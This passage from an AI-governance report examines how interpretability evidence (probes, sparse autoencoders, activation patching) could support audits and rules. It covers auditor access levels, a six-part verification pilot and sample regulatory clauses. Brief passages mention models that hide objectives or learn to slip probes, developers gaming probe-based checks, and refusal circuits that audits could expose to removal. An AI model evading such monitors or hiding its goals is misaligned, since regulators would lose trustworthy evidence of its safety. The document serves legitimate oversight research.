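| Reach a performance level | A body that holds secret test models | Known rates of misses and false alarms | Only for planted behaviours | Guidance now, perhaps a standard later |
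| Keep a named feature below a threshold | Only someone with the original dictionary | Proof that the feature is unique, means what its label says and predicts harm | No | None of them |

If a disclosure rule covers only existing internal analysis, a developer can comply by doing none. The rule should require developers that did no analysis to say so and explain why. Developers should also report searches that found nothing, along with how often the same method finds planted examples. Without that figure, readers may wrongly conclude that there was nothing to find.

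A performance rule might require auditors to find 90% of the behaviours planted in a set of test models and wrongly flag no more than 5% of clean ones. The auditors could use probes, SAEs or ordinary conversation, so the rule would not have to choose an internal unit. But the audit might not produce internal evidence. The best tools in the AuditBench comparison used only prompts, though they fell far short of 90%. The test models would have to stay secret, since a developer could tune its auditing tools to public ones.

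The hypothetical ban on an "active deception feature" is a rule of the fifth kind. A developer can still use a named latent as a private warning signal, because the developer controls the dictionary and nobody else has to reproduce the measurement.

### Access for verifiers

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors should have access to a model's internals. Like Seth and Sankarapu, they argue that black-box tests cannot prove that a problem is absent. With *white-box access* (full access to weights and activations, and the ability to fine-tune the model), auditors can search for failures more efficiently and study their causes. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, code and the results of internal tests.

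One of their examples shows how internal evidence could support an absence claim. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to users by adapting its answers to their politics. If a classifier could not tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander than a set of even-handed answers. This test needs no canonical feature, but few models would pass it, because a capable model almost has to represent what the user has just said, even if it never panders. Also, even if a simple classifier failed, a more complex one might succeed.

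Developers worry that outsiders will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest running the auditors' code on the developer's own servers, so the weights never leave. Auditors could first write and debug their tests on a mock model. They could also work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do. Some risk remains. An evaluator who sees the probabilities of a model's output tokens may be able to work out details of its architecture, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

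*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and notes that the same test works on any kind of model and that the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Deeper access should therefore supplement behavioural tests, not replace them.

Access has improved only a little since 2024. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that evaluators could sometimes read a model's chain of thought, but many still had only black-box access. Under the EU code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, yet external evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to model internals "highly limited" and notes that outside access in general depends on the developer's discretion. The European Commission's new powers could change this,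 but only for evaluators who work for the Commission.

The code asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels and match them to three standards that the code mentions:

| Level | What evaluators get | Matching standard in the code |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and outputs, with minimal information | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | A limited view of the internals, fine-tuning on their own data, and substantial information | "The state of the art" |
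| AL3 | Full access to activations and gradients, and comprehensive information | "More innovative" processes |

Probing only requires reading activations, so AL2 could be enough. Activation patching requires changing them, which takes AL3. On this reading, a developer could meet the "best practice" standard without allowing either probing or patching. A drafter who wants verifiers to be able to do both should replace "appropriate access" with "read and modify activations", which is close to the wording of the Commission's regulation.

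According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code also exempts a developer from using external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. If the code began to require interpretability skills that few evaluators have, more developers could use the second exemption.

### The six-part pilot

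The most detailed published proposal for using internal evidence is the voluntary pilot of Seth and Sankarapu. It combines access with a procedure that a second laboratory can repeat, and it has six parts:

1. **Claim form.** The developer claims that the model reliably behaves in a stated way in a stated context. A verifier must be able to decide whether it did, using test cases that the verifier controls. The example is a model that refuses detailed help with making biological weapons.
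2. **Three lines of evidence.** Besides ordinary refusal rates, the developer supplies a probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal. It also supplies a patching experiment that identifies components whose removal makes the model refuse less, and a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training and not earlier.
3. **Independent thresholds.** The verifier or another independent body sets minimum scores in advance. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95, removing the components must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the before-and-after difference must be positive. The developer and the verifier can agree on stricter values but not on looser ones.
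4. **Secure reproduction.** The verifier reruns the developer's published code inside a *trusted execution environment*, which is hardware that keeps the weights and training data sealed while the tests run.
5. **Compute limit.** Both sides work within a fixed budget, such as one day on one Nvidia H100 chip. This stops the verifier from running tests until one of them fails, and it limits the developer's costs.
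6. **Publication of failures.** The verifier publishes a report even if the evidence does not reproduce.

Other rules should copy the sixth part, because a regulator who sees only successes cannot tell how often a method fails. However, Seth and Sankarapu note that the techniques used to audit a refusal could also help someone find and disable the circuit behind it. For a model with public weights, the full report might therefore have to stay confidential.

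The claim form excludes "The model has no hidden objective", because no set of test cases can show whether it is true. The pilot therefore cannot verify the kind of absence claim that Seth and Sankarapu use to justify internal evidence. It can only add support for claims that behavioural tests already address.

The thresholds also need work. The figure of 0.95 draws on published scores for deception probes, but those probes did much worse on new kinds of deception. A probe for weapons requests might reach 0.95 just by recognising biological vocabulary. To rule that out, the test set would also need harmless biology questions.

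A drop of 1.5 standard deviations could mean very little. A model might refuse 98% of dangerous requests on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between batches of prompts. If removing a few components lowered the rate to 95%, that would be enough to pass, although the model would still refuse nearly all dangerous requests without them. Even if safety training had changed nothing, random noise would make the before-and-after difference positive about half the time.

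### Whether three kinds of evidence avoid canonical features

The three lines of evidence mostly do not need a canonical feature. The probe is built from labelled examples rather than a dictionary. The patching experiment shows that one set of components matters, but other sets may matter too.

However, the small XOR network still answered correctly after losing either pair of its units. Similarly, a model with two separate mechanisms for refusing would still refuse after the developer removed one. It would be more robust than a model with a single mechanism but less likely to pass, unless the developer found both mechanisms and removed them together.

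Agreement among the three lines is also weaker evidence than it looks if they share a mistake. Suppose that each line wrongly supports a claim 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three do so only 0.1% of the time. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that the shared test prompts have a flaw that misleads all three at once. The chance of false agreement is then

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1^3 \approx 5.1\%,$$

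which is about fifty times higher. The three lines should therefore use prompts that different people have written.

The lines of evidence may concern different things. A probe could detect the topic of a request in an early layer, while the components found by patching produce the refusal in a late one. A simple extra test of whether they are connected is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model still refuses. If refusals drop sharply, the direction matters for the behaviour.

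Rerunning the developer's code does not show that an analyst with other reasonable settings would agree, so the claim would still have to pass a filability test. The compute limit makes that difficult. A model with $N$ weights needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations per token. If an H100 chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, then in one day it can process about

$$\frac{4 \times 10^{14} \times 86{,}400}{2N} \text{ tokens}.$$

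For 70 billion weights, this is about 250 million tokens, or nearly 500,000 prompts of 500 tokens each. A Llama model of that size has 5,120 attention heads, so removing each head in turn would use up the whole budget on fewer than 100 prompts. For the Llama model with 405 billion weights and 16,128 heads, the budget would cover five prompts. (Neither model fits on one chip, so the verifier would use several for a shorter time.) A verifier could therefore check the components the developer named, but could not search the model properly for a rival set.

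### The main objection and what is feasible

Seth and Sankarapu call an assurance *fragile* if no independent party can reproducibly check it, or if the evidence does not support the claim. They think the strongest objection to their pilot is that it may produce a new kind of fragile assurance. A probe's results can be perfectly reproducible, and removing a circuit can have exactly the predicted effect, even if neither the probe nor the circuit has much to do with what keeps the model safe. Such evidence would look like a causal explanation and might convince a regulator more than a plain test score would.

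They reply that agreement among three methods is better than reliance on one, but the less independent the methods are, the less their agreement adds. They would narrow the claims if the pilot fails, which is fair for a voluntary trial but would not help a legislature that had already made the certificate compulsory.

Gaming strengthens the objection. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could train a model to have a tidy internal representation that satisfies the probe but does not control the model's behaviour in use. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists "probes a model learns to slip" among the weaknesses of current tools.

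Model size is another limit. Seth and Sankarapu estimate that probes and smaller patching experiments can already run in secure hardware on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They describe both full patching on models with 405 billion or more parameters and any before-and-after comparison that needs the base model as "aspirational". So even for a 70-billion-parameter model, only two of the three lines of evidence are readily available. A developer that already publishes its base models could supply the before-and-after comparison today, but others would have to hand over something they regard as a trade secret.

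Seth and Sankarapu envision a certificate that a developer would include in a 2028 submission under the EU's AI Act. It would come from a 72-hour secure audit and report the probe's AUROC, the effect of removing the components, and a digital fingerprint of the secure environment. The certificate would also need to state its context of use, because a reader couldn't tell from this information what it can be used for.

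### Broader and narrower proposals

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, requires considerably more than the pilot. Under its eight requirements, experts in the field of use, such as doctors or lawyers, first define the safety property. Technical auditors then locate the relevant circuits and validate them. Someone translates the findings into the experts' terms and estimates how much the explanation covers. If the developer corrects the model, the auditors check that the correction lasts and has no harmful side effects.

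According to the paper, current methods fail two requirements: locating circuits automatically at scale, and translating findings faithfully with known coverage. The pilot's claim is about behaviour, so it needs no translation, but the pilot does not estimate coverage or deal with corrections. Coverage matters most for claims that something is absent, because a search that finds nothing is no evidence about whatever the explanation leaves out.

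*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026), a similar eight-step research agenda, shows why corrections need their own checks. Suppose a medical model recommends against surgery for a 72-year-old, and an analyst finds a component that is active for this patient. The component may detect age or medical risk. To find out which, the analyst can compare a young patient with many risk factors to an elderly one with few. If a regulator ordered the developer to remove the "age feature" without this test, the developer might remove the model's ability to recognise dangerous operations.

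Lan and colleagues have a more modest proposal. They want short guidelines that researchers write together and keep revising. An auditor would check, for instance, that analysts followed up a probe with a causal test, repeated a patching experiment with different prompts, looked for relevant cases that a latent misses, and ran the same method on a random baseline. Orgad and colleagues add in their checklist that a finding should hold across random seeds and that a method should beat simple alternatives such as prompting.

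Lan and colleagues warn that nobody should adopt or trust such an audit system until people have tested it in practice, and that passing a checklist does not make a study correct. By that criterion, the pilot's thresholds are not ready for a law or a formal standard. But running the pilot could make them ready, so regulators could support both proposals by publishing the checks as guidance now and using the pilot to find out which thresholds are meaningful.

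### Two sample clauses

The first sample clause names a latent:

> The mean activation of the model's deception latent on the official test prompts shall not exceed 0.20.

The second names a procedure, a context of use and an error limit:

> (a) Before releasing a model, the developer shall obtain a reading from an accredited laboratory that follows Procedure P, version 1. The reading is the percentage of 10,000 test answers that the procedure flags.
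>
> (b) The regulator shall use the reading only to decide whether to investigate the model for false statements to users. A low reading is not evidence that the model lacks a hidden objective, and it does not replace any other test.
>
> (c) If the reading is below 4.0%, no investigation follows. If it is 5.0% or more, the regulator shall investigate. If it is between these values, the regulator's own laboratory shall repeat the measurement, and the regulator shall investigate if the new reading is 4.5% or more.
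>
> (d) Version 1 remains valid only while different laboratories' readings of the same model differ by less than 1.0 percentage point in at least 95% of comparisons.
>
> (e) Version 1 expires after two years unless the regulator renews it.

Procedure P would specify everything a reference procedure must specify, including the probe file or the recipe for making it. Suppose three laboratories apply both clauses to the same model. All numbers in this example are invented.

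| Laboratory | Latents in its SAE | First clause: reading | First clause: verdict | Second clause: reading | Second clause: verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 16,384, one of them labelled "deception" | 0.31 | Fail | 6.1% | Investigate |
| South | 131,072, three of them for kinds of deception | 0.12, 0.11 and 0.09 | Pass | 5.7% | Investigate |
| East | 16,384 from another seed, none labelled "deception" | None | Pass, or no verdict | 6.3% | Investigate |

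Under the first clause, the model fails at North and passes at South, so a developer that knew these results would hire South. Neither laboratory has made a mistake. South's larger dictionary has split the latent into three, each below the limit. Together they come to 0.32, but the clause does not require the laboratory to add them. East has nothing to measure, and the clause does not cover that case either.

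Under the second clause, all three laboratories use the same probe, so their dictionaries have no effect. Their readings still differ slightly because the model writes new answers each time. If about 5% of answers trigger a flag and the answers are independent, the standard deviation of a reading from chance alone is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.22 \text{ percentage points.}$$

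Two laboratories could then easily differ by about 0.6 points by chance (2.8 times the standard deviation), which leaves some room within the error limit for real differences in how they work. With only 2,000 answers, chance differences could reach about 1.4 points, which would exceed the limit even if every laboratory followed the procedure perfectly.

The gap between 4.0% and 5.0% equals the error limit, so one laboratory can clear a model that another would send for investigation only if their readings differ by more than 1.0 point. That should happen in at most one comparison in twenty. Suppose that a later version of the model reads 4.8% at North and 5.1% at South. South's reading triggers an investigation, and North's triggers a repeat. If the regulator's laboratory gets 4.6%, the model is investigated whichever laboratory the developer hired. If it gets 4.4%, the model is investigated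 only if the developer hired South. No rule with a cut-off can avoid this problem entirely, but here the developer and the regulator know how wide the uncertain range is, whereas under the first clause nobody knows how far apart two readings might be.

Under the second clause, everyone can still agree on a wrong answer. If the model had a hidden objective that the probe cannot detect, all three laboratories might report 1%. Paragraph (b) stops the developer from presenting that reading as proof of safety.

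The clause is not ready to become law either, because nobody has shown that models with readings above 5% mislead users more often than other models do. It would suit a voluntary trial. If the trial went well, a law could contain paragraphs (a) and (b), and the procedure and its numbers could go into a standard that the regulator can change.

### Review, replacement and cost

An expiry date makes the regulator decide whether a procedure still works. Two years is reasonable, since the EU code of practice's drafters suggested reviewing its safety chapter that often. The review should come sooner if laboratories exceed the error limit in a trial, or if someone shows that developers can lower the reading without making their models more honest.

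Seth and Sankarapu list findings that would change their minds within two or three years. A regulator could adopt two of them as reasons to let the clause lapse. One is that behavioural evaluators routinely catch hidden objectives before release without internal evidence. The other is that the three lines of evidence are no better than well-designed behavioural tests at distinguishing aligned models from misaligned ones that hide their misalignment well.

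Regulators also need to know which certificates a new discovery affects. Lan and colleagues propose a system that records the assumptions, experiments and other claims that each claim depends on, and alerts people when one of them turns out to be false. For example, Cooney and colleagues found the threshold discrepancy in the Goldowsky-Dill probe's released code. If certificates had relied on that code, a regulator with such a record could have identified every affected certificate the same day.

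What happens to old readings should depend on why the regulator replaces the procedure. If the new version is only cheaper or more precise, old readings can remain valid until each model's next test. If the old version missed a kind of deception, developers should retest every model still on sale. If the old version fails before a new one is ready, the duty to take a reading should lapse. Developers would then return to behavioural tests and verifier access, and would not have to keep reporting a number known to be wrong.

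Chip time would be a minor cost, since renting an H100 at a few dollars an hour comes to less than $100 a day. Skilled staff, secure hardware and delay cost far more. Charnock and colleagues note that longer evaluations tie up the developer's employees and can delay a release, and that the model may change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators test the wrong version.

The developer should pay to have its model measured but should not choose the laboratory. A laboratory that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could collect a fee from each developer and assign the laboratory itself. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing, where US law requires auditors to avoid conflicts of interest.

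It would be better to fund the reference procedure, the secret test models and the trials between laboratories with public money, because all developers would use them and none should control them. Seth and Sankarapu also recommend public-interest funding because most external evaluators are in the United States and Britain. Without it, other countries would have to rely on foreign organisations to check whether a model meets their laws.
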